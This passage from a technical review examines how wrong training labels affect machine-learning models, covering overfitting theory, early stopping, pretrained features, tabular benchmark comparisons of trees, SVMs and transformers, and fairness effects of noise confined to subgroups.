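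These conditions are demanding for a fixed distribution in infinitely many dimensions, where Bartlett and colleagues show that the variances must shrink at almost exactly one particular rate. Many more patterns of variance meet the conditions if the dimension is finite and grows faster than the number of examples. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) extends the analysis to other ways of measuring the length of the weight vector, and finds that results can differ greatly between Gaussian and non-Gaussian data. Bartlett and colleagues also say that their theorem does not directly apply to deep networks, even very wide ones that behave almost linearly, because the features of such networks break its independence assumption.

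Mallinar and colleagues considered the more common situation in which the dimension is fixed and the dataset grows. They analysed kernel regression, which amounts to linear regression on a very large set of transformed features. If the variances of these features fall as i^(−α) with α above 1, the test error of an interpolating fit approaches ασ², where σ² is the variance of the unavoidable noise. The overfitting is therefore tempered, with an excess error of (α − 1)σ². For the Laplace kernel on d-dimensional data, the excess is σ²/d, or a tenth of the noise variance in ten dimensions. The smoother Gaussian kernel overfits catastrophically. Adding a fixed positive penalty on the weights makes the fit benign with either kernel. The derivation uses approximations from statistical physics that are not fully rigorous, but simulations agreed with the results.

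A very wide ReLU network trained to convergence behaves like a Laplace-type kernel, so the theory predicts tempered overfitting for it. Mallinar and colleagues also found tempered overfitting in ordinary networks trained until they interpolated. When they trained a large image network to distinguish animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10 photographs, its error rose with the fraction of flipped labels and levelled off above zero as the training set grew. In their classification experiments, each additional percentage point of flipped labels eventually lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, much as it does for a single-nearest-neighbour classifier.

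Stopping training early changed the result. On images of the digits 0 and 1 from house numbers, networks stopped at the best moment approached zero error as the data grew, even with many flipped labels. The same architecture can therefore be close to benign or clearly tempered depending on how long it trains. The datasets were moderate in size, and Mallinar and colleagues leave open whether some tasks produce benign or catastrophic overfitting in networks that fit their training data exactly.

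### Why the wrong labels come last

Gradient descent changes the weights in the direction that reduces the average loss fastest. When many examples share a feature and require the same weight change to fit it, their contributions add up, so each step changes the weights more for that feature than for a peculiarity of a single example.

A linear model with two features is enough to show the effect. The training set has ten medical scans, nine labelled correctly and one positive scan labelled negative. The class feature is +1 for positive scans and −1 for negative ones. The smudge feature is 1 for the mislabelled scan, the only one with a smudge, and 0 for the others. The score is a weighted sum of the two features, and training fits it to labels of +1 and −1 using squared loss. Both weights start at zero. Each step adds to each weight half the average, over the ten scans, of (label − score)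 × feature.

| Steps | Weight on class feature | Weight on smudge | Score of the mislabelled scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | −0.05 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.71 | −0.19 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.85 | −0.68 | 0.18 |
| 14 | 0.88 | −0.90 | −0.02 |
| Limit | 1.00 | −2.00 | −1.00 |

For the first 13 steps, the model assigns the mislabelled scan its true class, because the nine correct scans determine most of the weight on the class feature. The errors on the correct scans shrink during training. By step 10, each correct scan misses its target by only 0.15, while the mislabelled one misses by 1.18 and has become the largest single influence. The model can reduce that error only by using the smudge. Once it fits all ten labels, it classifies every new positive scan with a smudge as negative. A model stopped at any of the first 13 steps would have classified those scans correctly.

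Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) proved in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* that the same sequence occurs in a linear classifier with many features. They draw the data from two Gaussian clusters and replace a fixed share of the labels at random. Early in training, the gradient points roughly towards the correct boundary, and accuracy against the true labels improves even on the mislabelled examples. Meanwhile, the correctly labelled examples contribute less to the gradient and the mislabelled ones contribute more, until the classifier memorises every wrong label. The proof requires the number of features to be close to, but below, the number of examples, so that the classifier has enough parameters to memorise the labels.

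*Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise* (Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak, 2019) analyses the Jacobian of a network with one hidden layer, which is a table of how much each prediction changes when each weight changes. The analysis assumes that the inputs form tight clusters and that every member of a cluster has the same true class. A few patterns of weight change move the predictions for whole clusters together and have a large effect per step. These patterns are enough to correct the clean part of the error. Fitting a wrong label takes much longer because separating an example from near-identical neighbours relies on patterns with a small effect. If two inputs are a distance ε apart and their labels differ by δ, the weights must move at least a distance proportional to δ/ε to fit both.

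Under these assumptions, Li and colleagues prove that a network recovers the true label of every training example if training stops after a certain number of steps, which is at most proportional to the number of clusters. The structure they assume has some empirical support. In a network trained on two classes from CIFAR-10, only 10 to 20 of the 10,000 patterns for the images examined had more than a tenth of the strongest pattern's effect.

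*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) derives the same two stages in a simplified network that learns its own features rather than behaving almost linearly. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) also shows them clearly in measurements of small fully connected networks. After five passes through the data, these networks gave the true class for 96% of the corrupted examples at ρ = 0.2 and for 83% at ρ = 0.8. Accuracy on clean test data peaked between the third and sixth pass, and memorisation began around the tenth to twelfth.

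Networks do not always fit correct labels before wrong ones. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports that networks trained on arithmetic with some wrong answers fitted the wrong answers first. These networks were trained on the whole dataset at every step, and a small network trained the same way on handwritten digits showed a similar order. The paper's explanation is that an example with a wrong label can change the network's weights more than one with a correct label. Training on the whole dataset cannot explain the reversal on its own, because Liu and colleagues and Li and colleagues proved their theorems in the same setting. Their proofs also require that correct examples move the weights in a shared direction from the start of training. In arithmetic, the rule behind the correct answers may not correspond to any simple direction in an untrained network, but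 that would not explain the result on digits.

### What pretrained features should change

In the account above, a network's tolerance of wrong labels depends on the gap between directions shared across training examples and those specific to individual examples. Pretraining on other data, or on the same data without labels, can widen that gap before the network is trained on any wrong labels.

Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Investigating Why Contrastive Learning Benefits Robustness against Label Noise*, analysed contrastive learning, which trains a network without labels to give similar outputs to altered copies of one image and different outputs to different images. They assume that each class consists of sub-classes, such as apples and oranges within fruit, that altered copies of images from one sub-class closely resemble each other, and that copies from different sub-classes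 rarely coincide. Under these assumptions, the learned features have one strong direction per sub-class, aligned with the true labels, and little variance in other directions. A linear layer trained on these features with a suitable weight penalty can therefore learn the classes easily but can hardly fit individual label errors.

If the sub-classes are perfectly compact and separate, the linear layer recovers every true training label as long as the share of wrong labels is below

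1 / (1 + c × n_max/n_min),

where n_max and n_min are the sizes of the largest and smallest sub-class, and c is the largest share of any sub-class's errors that go to a single wrong class. With ten classes, equal sub-classes and symmetric noise, c is 1/9 and the limit is 90%, the same as the limit that Priebe and colleagues proved for the best possible decision. If the largest sub-class has five times as many examples as the smallest, the limit falls to 64%. If, in addition, all the errors in a sub-class go to one wrong class, it falls to 17%. Features that separate the sub-classes less cleanly lower it further. The guarantee covers the training examples, and Xue and colleagues rely on experiments to show that accuracy on new images follows the same pattern.

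Contrastive pretraining gives weaker protection when all the layers are fine-tuned. Xue and colleagues found that it shrank the smaller singular values of the network's Jacobian, which slowed memorisation but did not prevent it.

A small classifier trained on frozen features can still overfit. In *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations*, Wang and Zhang (2026) trained only a linear classifier on the outputs of three image networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They used 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and a default weight penalty. With features from EfficientNet-B0, accuracy on clean test images was 88.8% with no training labels flipped, 68.3% with 20% flipped and 49.0% with 40% flipped.

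These features have 1,280 dimensions, but the first 40 principal directions contained almost 99% of the measured separation between the classes. At 40% noise, a classifier restricted to the first 60 directions reached 85.0% accuracy. Using all 1,280 dimensions with a stronger penalty worked at least as well. In a comparison that used 1,000 clean images to choose the settings, this approach reached 85.9% and the restricted classifier reached 84.1%.

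The linear theory suggests why the default did so badly. In ordinary least squares, noise adds error in proportion to the number of directions divided by the number of examples. With 5,000 examples, that ratio is 0.26 for 1,280 directions and 0.012 for 60. Benign overfitting would need far more minor directions than examples. EfficientNet-B0 supplied enough directions to fit much of the noise but too few to make it harmless. The experiments show that good features protect a classifier only if something also limits its use of the minor directions. They used only convolutional networks, symmetric noise and three random seeds, so they do not show how large transformers behave.

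### Errors that many examples share

Early learning favours correct labels only because they form the more consistent pattern. Biased noise forms a consistent pattern too.

Suppose the scan example is expanded to 1,000 scans, of which 100 are positive but recorded as negative. If each of the 100 has a different smudge that appears on no other scan, the model takes about 1,300 steps to start giving them their wrong labels. If all 100 have the same smudge, perhaps because they came from one faulty scanner, the averages are the same as in the ten-scan example, and the model starts giving them their wrong labels at step 14. The period in which early stopping helps is about a hundred times shorter in the second dataset, although both have 10% of their labels wrong.

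The theorem of Li and colleagues assumes that the share of wrong labels is limited in every cluster, to at most a quarter when there are two classes labelled +1 and −1. If 5% of all labels are wrong and the errors are spread evenly over 20 equal clusters, the condition holds. It fails if the same errors fill one cluster, because every label there is then wrong. Nothing in the training data distinguishes these errors from correct labels, and by the same theorem the network learns them as quickly as the correct labels elsewhere. Xue and colleagues' limit likewise makes sense only if errors are spread over the sub-classes, because a linear layer gives near-identical examples the same prediction.

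When the wrong labels are a minority within the subgroup, the network can still classify the clear cases correctly. In the lender example, however, a network that can recognise the mistreated district would learn the shifted threshold as a regular property of that district's applicants, and stopping training early would not restore the correct threshold. Better pretrained features could make this worse if they make the district easier to recognise. The same applies to correctly labelled but skewed data, where a misleading background shared by many images is also easy to learn early.

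Developers usually decide when to stop training by monitoring accuracy on a held-out validation set. Symmetric errors in the validation labels shrink the measured differences between models but preserve their order, so with enough examples developers can still find the best stopping point. If the validation labels have the same bias as the training labels, measured accuracy rises as the model learns that bias.

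### Transformers

Proofs of benign overfitting in transformers cover only very small models and artificial data. *Understanding Generalization in Transformers* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) analyzes one attention layer followed by a linear layer. Each input has two tokens, one carrying a fixed signal for the class and the other pure Gaussian noise. The result depends on N × SNR², where N is the number of examples and SNR is the length of the signal vector divided by the typical length of the noise vector. If the product is at least some constant, the model learns the signal first and the overfitting is benign. If it is small enough, the model learns the noise tokens and the test loss stays high. With an SNR of 0.1, for example, N × SNR² is 100 for 10,000 examples and 0.1 for 10 examples.

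With 1,000 examples, equally strong signal and noise, and a target training loss of 0.1, the proof's stated condition requires tokens with at least 10¹⁶ dimensions, whereas language models represent tokens with vectors of thousands of numbers. In language, the signal is also spread over many tokens and depends on their combination. The data definition also ties the signal token to the recorded label instead of the true one. As written, an example with a flipped label also has the signal of the wrong class, so its features match the wrong label, whereas in ordinary label noise they still match the true class.

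*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) finds that a similar condition on N × SNR² applies to simplified image transformers trained on inputs altered to mislead them. *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers* (2026) reports experiments on in-context learning, in which a trained model uses labelled examples in its input to label a new one, the query, without any change to its weights. When only the labels of the supplied examples were noisy, the model could reproduce them and still predict well in almost every configuration. When the query labels used in training were also noisy, raising the dimension could make performance collapse unless the signal was strengthened to match.

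Experiments with language models on arithmetic are closer to practice, though they come without a proof. *Reason to Rote* (2025) trained models on reasoning problems with some wrong answers, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143 instead of 5485. The models first learned the general method and often gave correct answers even to the corrupted problems. Later they memorised the wrong answers. By the end they were almost perfect at reproducing the training answers, both right and wrong, and at solving new problems. This looks like benign overfitting, but arithmetic is a favourable case because the numbers in each problem fully determine the correct answer, and a wrong sum such as 7143 follows no rule that the model could apply to new problems.

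## Model classes compared on the same corrupted tables

Noise sweeps measure how much accuracy a model class loses on ordinary data, a loss the theory cannot predict. To compare classes, researchers train several kinds of model on the same corrupted copy of a dataset. Many of these comparisons use tables, in which each row is a case and each column a feature, because support vector machines, trees and neural networks can all learn from them.

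### Random errors in the Fault Lines benchmark

Jackson, Groth and Harmouch (2025), in *Fault Lines*, trained 22 kinds of model on 15 tables with two classes each. The tables cover subjects such as hospital readmission, credit and unemployment, and range from 2,220 rows to about 4 million. The models include logistic regression, a support vector machine, feedforward networks, three popular systems for boosting decision trees, and transformers built for tables. The strongest of these transformers, the FT Transformer, treats each feature of a row as a token and uses attention to compute each token's weight from the row itself.

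Jackson and colleagues flipped between 5% and 50% of the training labels at random. For most models, they reused settings such as learning rates and tree depths from an earlier benchmark, TableShift, and they searched for settings where TableShift had none. The table gives percentages averaged over the datasets. Medium noise combines the runs at 10% and 20%, and high noise combines those at 30% and 40%.

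| Model | No noise, accuracy / AUC | Medium noise, accuracy / AUC | High noise, accuracy / AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust-GBDT (boosted trees with a noise-aware loss) | 85.35 / 82.96 | 84.91 / 81.38 | 84.26 / 78.97 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 85.06 / 83.95 | 84.88 / 81.92 | 83.61 / 78.77 |
| FT Transformer (13 tables) | 85.05 / 82.44 | 85.02 / 81.08 | 84.01 / 80.98 |
| MLP (plain feedforward network) | 83.24 / 78.16 | 83.04 / 76.64 | 82.16 / 73.94 |
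| ResNet (deep feedforward network) | 83.77 / 80.95 | 83.41 / 80.02 | 81.98 / 76.93 |
| Support vector machine | 83.43 / 78.26 | 81.15 / 76.39 | 78.11 / 71.83 |
| Group DRO (trained for the worst-off group; 9 tables) | 82.02 / 78.49 | 80.51 / 76.14 | 78.31 / 70.62 |
| MixUp (trained on blends of examples; 9 tables) | 77.11 / 77.13 | 75.74 / 75.12 | 73.51 / 72.74 |

Under high noise, the support vector machine loses 5.3 points of accuracy and CatBoost loses 1.5, but their AUC losses are close, at 6.4 and 5.2 points. Accuracy understates the damage to CatBoost because several of the tables have a very rare class (sepsis, for example, occurs in about 1% of cases). On those tables, a model can rank cases badly and still be right about nearly all of them by predicting the common class. The FT Transformer loses little on either measure.

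Jackson and colleagues found no statistically significant loss of accuracy in the stronger models up to 40% noise. The loss became significant only at 50%, where the labels carry no information. This is weak evidence of robustness. The test compares accuracy on the same 15 tables at two noise levels, and accuracy varies so much between tables that even a mean fall of about 6 points was not significant.

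The ranking also depends on the benchmark's setup. Its support vector machine is a linear baseline, so the result does not apply to kernel machines. A weight penalty suited to the original labels may be too weak for noisy ones, and the hinge loss is most sensitive to large errors when the penalty is weak.

Tuning matters for the FT Transformer too. At 30% noise, it lost 0.8 points of accuracy with its best settings, but 2.2 points on average across all the settings tried. Boosted trees lost little in either case. A developer who has to choose settings using a small or noisy validation set may get a result closer to the average than to the best.

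Noise did the most harm on wide tables. Jackson and colleagues correlated five characteristics of the tables with how much accuracy and AUC each of four models lost. Nine of the 40 correlations were significant at the 5% level, where chance would produce about two, and all nine involved the number of columns or the ratio of features to rows. This pattern fits the theory of least squares, in which noise adds error in proportion to the number of features per example. Losses were slightly smaller on tables with more rows, but that correlation was weak and not significant. The FT Transformer's figures leave out two tables that had too many features for it. It lost more accuracy on wider tables, so its average loss would probably be larger if those two were included.

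### Errors in one subgroup and one direction

To create biased noise, Jackson and colleagues picked one subgroup in each table, such as people in poverty in the hypertension data. They flipped labels in that subgroup at a rate of 30%, mainly in one direction, and left all other labels unchanged. The subgroups make up between 19% and 33% of their tables, so the overall flip rate was only about 7%.

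Those few errors lowered ResNet's AUC by 4.4% on average, about as much as randomly flipping 30% to 40% of all labels. On the hypertension table, CatBoost's accuracy also fell faster under biased noise than under random noise at the same overall rate. A shifted decision threshold for the whole subgroup would explain both results.

Differences between groups also widened. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap in equal opportunity grew by 0.216 on average, and the largest mean increases were 0.143 for demographic parity and 0.348 for equalised odds. Predictive parity, which holds when a positive prediction is equally likely to be correct in every group, changed substantially for some models and hardly at all for others. The equalised-odds gap grew by 0.254 for ResNet but only 0.037 for TabTransformer, a transformer for tables.

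AUC was a poor guide to these gaps. In the income data, ResNet treated the groups much less equally after the corruption, although its AUC hardly changed. In the intensive care mortality data, ResNet's AUC fell sharply while the fairness measures stayed fairly stable.

Accuracy was also a poor guide in the unemployment data, where it stayed at about 97% in every condition. Only about 3.5% of the people in that table are unemployed, so a model that predicts everyone is employed scores nearly as well. Under biased noise, logistic regression's equal-opportunity gap between racial groups rose from about 0.16 to 0.79. The gap for Label Group DRO, a variant of Group DRO that also uses labels to form groups, rose from almost zero to about 0.9. Group DRO methods give extra weight to the group with the highest loss, which in corrupted data may be the group with the most wrong labels.

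The formula for class-conditional noise explains why accuracy stays steady. The errors record employed members of one racial group as unemployed with a probability of about 0.3. If η is the true probability of unemployment, the recorded probability in that group is 0.3 + 0.7η, which passes 0.5 once η passes 0.29. A model that can identify the group will therefore predict unemployment too readily for its members. Few people have a true probability between 0.29 and 0.5, so overall accuracy barely changes. But so few people are unemployed that changing a small number of predictions can greatly change the share of unemployed people the model detects, and this share changes only in the affected group.

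The two transformers started with gaps close to zero in these data and ended with moderate ones, at most 0.144 in demographic parity. A model that never predicts unemployment also has an equal opportunity gap of zero, so a zero gap does not by itself show that a model is fair.

Jackson and colleagues then compared the FT Transformer with XGBoost, the most robust of the boosting systems. Under biased noise, the transformer's best AUC was higher on 10 of 13 tables, and it lost a third less AUC on average. If the two models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 9% of the time. Comparing best runs also favours the model whose runs vary more, and the transformer's accuracy varied more across settings, with a standard deviation of 6.2% against 2.0% for XGBoost. Its average over all settings fell further than XGBoost's.

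The paper suggests, without testing the idea, that the transformer did better because attention may give less weight to corrupted inputs, while XGBoost splits on features tied to the corruption. But the noise changed only the labels, so there were no corrupted features for attention to discount. The transformer may instead have relied less on the feature that defines the subgroup, and the benchmark cannot distinguish between these explanations.

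Methods designed for fairness gave limited protection, although they had information about which feature the errors depended on. The equalised-odds gap grew by over 300% with FairRS, which searches at random for suitable fairness constraints. FairEG was the steadiest, but its AUC on clean data was 24% below CatBoost's. Constraints on demographic parity were generally less affected by the errors than constraints on equalised odds. This is probably because demographic parity depends only on the model's decisions, whereas a training method has to calculate equalised odds from the recorded labels, including the wrong ones.

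Errors confined to the overlap of two characteristics were even harder to notice. In a table of American colleges, the overlap covered 6.5% of rows. As the flip rate inside it rose from 10% to 40%, the equalised-odds gap linked to veteran status grew by more than 200%. Across the benchmark, such noise had little effect on overall performance.

### Forests and support vector machines change places

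Fault Lines does not include random forests, but Ghosh and colleagues compared forests of 100 trees with single trees and support vector machines on six public datasets. They required at least 50 examples in every leaf. The table gives accuracy on clean test labels, averaged over ten runs, first with the original training labels and then with 40% of them flipped.

| Dataset | Single tree | Random forest | Support vector machine |
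|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 92.4 → 83.7 | 96.1 → 91.9 | 96.4 → 83.5 |
| German credit | 72.1 → 65.3 | 69.0 → 69.2 | 75.2 → 60.9 |
| Splice (DNA sequences) | 91.4 → 73.6 | 94.6 → 81.9 | 90.9 → 67.2 |
| Spam | 89.0 → 79.6 | 91.8 → 88.7 | 89.7 → 69.2 |
| White wine | 75.4 → 66.6 | 76.6 → 71.1 | 75.6 → 61.5 |
| Magic (telescope signals) | 84.1 → 78.3 | 85.8 → 82.7 | 83.0 → 71.5 |

The average loss in accuracy is about 5 points for forests, 10 for single trees and 16 for support vector machines. One of the forests' best results, on the German credit data, is misleading. The forest's accuracy stays at 69% at every noise level, but 70% of cases belong to one class, so it has probably learned little beyond predicting that class. Its trees could make few splits, because there were only about 600 training examples and each leaf had to hold at least 50.

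The support vector machine failed in the same way on two artificial datasets of 40,000 points that a straight line separates perfectly. With 30% of labels flipped, a linear machine scored 90% on one and 80% on the other. Those are the shares of the larger class, so it had evidently put every point in that class. Trees and forests stayed above 99.9%. They also kept at least 95% accuracy on all four artificial datasets when 40% of labels were flipped in one class and 20% in the other. In these datasets a point's position fully determines its class, so a shifted threshold changes no decisions.

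Le Baher, Lemaire and Trinquart (2020), in *On the intrinsic robustness to noise of some leading classifiers*, found the opposite ranking. They trained 42,000 models by running ten algorithms on 14 datasets at 12 noise levels. Random forests did very well on clean labels but were among the worst on noisy ones, while logistic regression and a linear support vector machine lost little performance. The two studies' rankings conflict even on the collection of spam emails they share, where both tested flip rates up to about 40%.

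The two studies used the same names for different models. Le Baher and colleagues let trees grow until a leaf could hold a single example, so a mislabeled example could produce a leaf that predicts the wrong label. Their support vector machine had a linear boundary, a squared hinge loss and a fixed weight penalty. On the spam data, Ghosh and colleagues used one with a flexible Gaussian kernel and chose its settings on validation data that were also noisy. The measures also differ, since Le Baher and colleagues reported AUC and two measures adjusted for class balance instead of plain accuracy.

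Le Baher and colleagues scaled the noise to the size of the rarer class, so a noise level of 1.0 means that 47% of labels are wrong in a nearly balanced mushroom dataset but only 1.8% in a truck fault dataset. They measured robustness by dividing each model's score with noise by its score without noise, which favours models that score poorly without noise. XGBoost with the unhinged loss kept a large share of its performance, but versions with ordinary losses usually had higher absolute scores.

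Changing only the kernel can move a support vector machine from one end of a ranking to the other. *The effect of mislabeled phenotypic status on the identification of mutation-carriers* (Biffani, Pausch and colleagues, 2017) used genetic markers to identify the 126 carriers of a harmful mutation among 3,116 cattle. The next table gives the share of true carriers that each model missed. Lasso is logistic regression with a penalty that sets many weights to zero, and the radial kernel allows a curved boundary.

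| Labels flipped | Lasso | Radial support vector machine | Linear support vector machine | Random forest | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 12% | 0% | 28% | 100% |
| 5% | 11% | 13% | 72% | 70% | 91% |
| 10% | 9% | 8% | 97% | 93% | 81% |
| 20% | 24% | 13% | 100% | 88% | 95% |

Every model in the experiment kept an overall accuracy above 95%, because only about 4% of the cattle carry the mutation and labeling every animal a non-carrier is about 96% accurate. Noise is especially damaging when one class is this rare. If 10% of labels are flipped at random, about 73% of the animals recorded as carriers are not carriers.

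These results likely depend on how freely each model could use some 1,500 markers to fit individual errors, which Lasso's penalty restricts. The shape of the boundary does not explain them, since Lasso and the linear support vector machine both use flat boundaries. The exact percentages are unreliable because each test set contained only about 38 carriers. For example, the radial support vector machine missed 44% of carriers at 17.5% noise but 13% at 20%.

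Random forests and linear support vector machines each did well in one of these three studies and badly in the other two. The linear machine also did badly in Fault Lines. Neither model class ranked consistently across the four studies, though the results for forests fit the theory about leaf size.

### Boosted trees

Boosted trees kept most of their accuracy under random noise in Fault Lines, although theory predicts that noise should hurt boosting because mislabelled examples gain influence with each round. *Training Gradient Boosted Decision Trees on Tabular Data Containing Label Noise* (Eisenbürger, Otten and colleagues, 2024) followed XGBoost through 100 rounds of training and found both robustness and harm, at different times.

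On measurements of seven varieties of dry bean, with 10% of labels wrong, the model at first predicted the true class for most of the mislabelled beans, then gradually predicted the wrong label for more of them. The two predictions became equally common after about 95 rounds under symmetric noise and about 60 under pair noise, where all the mislabelled beans in a class get the same wrong label. At a noise rate of 30%, accuracy on clean test data fell as accuracy on the noisy training labels rose, and it fell faster under pair noise.

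On a separate forest-cover dataset, mislabeled examples already influenced the model about 1.5 times as strongly as the others by the tenth round. So boosted trees learn in the same order as many neural networks, and early stopping protects them too. How robust XGBoost appears depends partly on the number of rounds. Eisenbürger and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so the exact round numbers may differ in another run.

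### Pretrained models for tables

TabPFN is a transformer pretrained on about 130 million artificial tables. Its developers generated each table from a random network of causes and effects with random disturbances, hid some of the labels, and trained the transformer to predict them from the labelled rows. For a new task, TabPFN takes the whole training table as input and learns from it in context. In *TabPFN*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2025) describe this as approximate Bayesian inference, in which each prediction averages over the processes that could have produced the table, weighted by how plausible they are.

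This may give TabPFN an advantage over models trained from scratch. The features in its artificial training tables often only partly determine the label, so it has already been trained on cases where a rule explains most rows and the rest are due to chance. It is uncertain whether those tables also contain flipped labels, because the developers have not published them.

Zhang and colleagues tested the second version of TabPFN on two artificial five-feature problems from Cannings and colleagues. With 30% of labels flipped, it came close to the lowest achievable error once it had 5,000 or more training examples, compared with 2,000 on clean labels. At 40% noise, it did noticeably worse with small training sets.

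Linear discriminant analysis failed on the problem where 90% of cases belong to one class, as the theory predicts, and nearest neighbours were less robust than TabPFN in most settings. Zhang and colleagues did not fit trees or support vector machines in this experiment, so its results don't show how TabPFN compares with the strongest alternatives. TabPFN's developers have since released versions that handle much larger tables.

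*TabICLv2* (2026), which introduces a similar pretrained model, does include tree-based methods in its comparison. It uses six real datasets on which existing models already ranked cases very well, which suggests that the original labels contain little noise. Up to half of the training labels were then replaced with random ones. The new model tended to lose less performance than the tree-based methods. If the random labels were split evenly between two classes, half of them would be correct by chance, so replacing 50% of the labels would flip only 25%.

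*Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (2026) reports that TabPFN's AUC did not fall with up to 35% of labels flipped, in data with two informative features. Most of the model's attention stayed on those two features. The paper suggests that TabPFN relies less on labels that conflict with the overall pattern in the table. But symmetric noise does not change the correct ranking of cases, so any method with enough data should approach a flat AUC on such a simple problem.

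Pretraining on artificial tables can also do harm. Zhang and colleagues found that TabPFN predicted much worse than ordinary least squares when 100 features all had the same effect on a numerical outcome, and more data did not help. They suspect that such problems were rare in its pretraining data. All the label-noise experiments described here used random errors, so they do not show how these models respond to biased errors.

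### What practitioners can take from the comparisons

Jackson and colleagues suggest that practitioners dealing with random entry errors use robust boosting with moderate regularisation or a loss designed for noise. The accuracy results support this, although Robust-GBDT still lost 4 points of AUC under high noise. They also suggest trying transformers while monitoring how much results vary between runs, and reducing the number of features in wide tables. The correlations with table width make that last suggestion reasonable, but the benchmark did not test whether removing features helps.

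They advise developers to alternate between cleaning data and tuning models, checking the effect each time. Checking matters because automatic cleaning can lower accuracy, as Eisenbürger and colleagues found. On the forest-cover data with 30% pair noise, XGBoost reached 77% accuracy without any cleaning, but only 73% to 75% after each of eight automatic cleaning methods. In the case they examined closely, about 40% of the examples marked as wrong had correct labels. On a small breast cancer dataset, however, the best cleaning method raised accuracy from 90% to 93%.

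The best-supported recommendations concern subgroups. Jackson and colleagues call for domain experts to check labels in high-stakes uses, for audits that sample labels from sensitive subgroups, and for several fairness measures alongside predictive performance. An audit that samples from the whole table would easily miss the kind of noise they injected. In the unemployment data, where the affected group is 23% of the table, a random sample of 200 rows would contain about 47 of its members and about 14 wrong labels, while 200 rows sampled only from the group would contain about 60 wrong labels.

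They also recommend testing a pipeline with simulated noise before using it. Rankings change with leaf size, kernel, number of rounds and class balance, so a noise sweep on the developer's own table, run with the intended settings, is better evidence than a published ranking. The injected errors should include some that affect one subgroup in one direction. However, the true errors in a table are unknown, so the test only measures how a model responds to errors its developer thought of.

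## Wrong labels in the training of neural networks, with and without pretraining

Two well-known experiments on image classifiers seem to conflict on how neural networks respond to wrong labels. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) randomly relabelled all 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Several standard networks learned to reproduce all or nearly all of the random labels, and then classified new photographs no better than chance. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained networks on handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, with 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one. Their best network still classified 91% of new digits correctly.

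Most of the conflict disappears once we count the random labels that are correct by chance. In the second experiment, each digit has 101 labels. One is certainly correct and about ten of the others are correct by chance, so the correct class receives about 11 labels, or 10.9%. Each of the nine wrong classes receives about ten, or 9.9%. The flip rate is therefore 89.1%, just under the 90% limit that Priebe and colleagues proved for ten classes. In the first experiment, every class receives 10% of the labels, so the labels carry no information about the correct class.

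A lead of one label in 101 is too small to identify the correct class of a single image reliably, because chance alone typically moves the difference between two classes by four or five labels. But MNIST has about 6,000 training images of each digit, which together carry roughly 606,000 labels in this design. Over all of these, the correct class leads each wrong one by about 6,000 labels, while chance alone would typically produce a difference of a few hundred. A network benefits from this lead if it gives similar images similar outputs, because it then in effect pools their labels.

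Zhang and colleagues also randomised only part of the labels. The networks again fitted the whole training set, and their error on new images rose steadily with the share of random labels. Rolnick and colleagues instead kept all the clean labels and added random ones. With ten random labels per clean one, their 101-layer network reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Randomising 90% of the labels produces the same mix as adding nine random labels per clean one, since in both cases the correct class receives 19% of the labels and each wrong class 9%. But randomising leaves only about 5,000 clean labels, while adding labels keeps them all. Rolnick and colleagues conclude that losing correct examples does more harm than gaining wrong ones.

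Another difference is that Rolnick and colleagues mostly reused the same images, each with its correct label once and random labels the other times. A network cannot give one image several different labels, so it could not memorise this noise. To check whether that mattered, they trained a network on 2,500 correctly labelled MNIST images and put the random labels on other MNIST images. Accuracy was almost the same. But MNIST has only 60,000 training images, so the check can have covered at most 23 random labels per correct one.

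The amount of data needed also fits the theory. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, the network needed about 2,000 clean labels when each came with ten random labels, and about 10,000 when each came with fifty. With α random labels per clean one, the correct class leads every other class by 1/(1 + α) of the labels, and the total sample needed should grow with the inverse square of that lead. The number of clean labels needed should then grow in proportion to 1 + α, which is a factor of 4.6 between these two cases, close to the measured factor of 5. Counting the random labels, the training set grew from about 22,000 examples to about 510,000.

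### Network size and the position of the errors

Larger networks lost accuracy more slowly in these experiments. At 100 random labels per clean one, a perceptron, which has a single layer of weights, fell to 40% accuracy on MNIST. Networks with hidden layers did better, and a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, did best. Capacity to memorise labels cannot explain this ranking, because the perceptron did worst even though it has fewer than 8,000 weights and could not memorise 60,000 random labels. The networks also differed in design, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size. A convolutional network recognises a stroke wherever it appears, so it can pool labels over more images.

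Rolnick and colleagues next skewed the wrong labels towards particular classes, with 20 noisy labels per clean one. Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until the most common wrong label was almost as frequent as the correct one. It made little difference whether that wrong label was a digit that networks often confuse with the true one. The content of the mislabelled images mattered more. Photographs from a related collection, CIFAR-100, with random CIFAR-10 labels reduced accuracy only about half as much as mislabelled CIFAR-10 images did, and images of pure static did not reduce it at all. Static does not resemble anything in the test set, so what the network learns about it hardly affects how it classifies the test images.

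Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, studied where label errors fall. If the errors in each class are spread evenly over s wrong classes, the correct label remains the most common as long as the flip rate is below s/(s + 1), which is 67% for two wrong classes and 83% for five. These limits assume that every example in a class is equally likely to be mislabeled.

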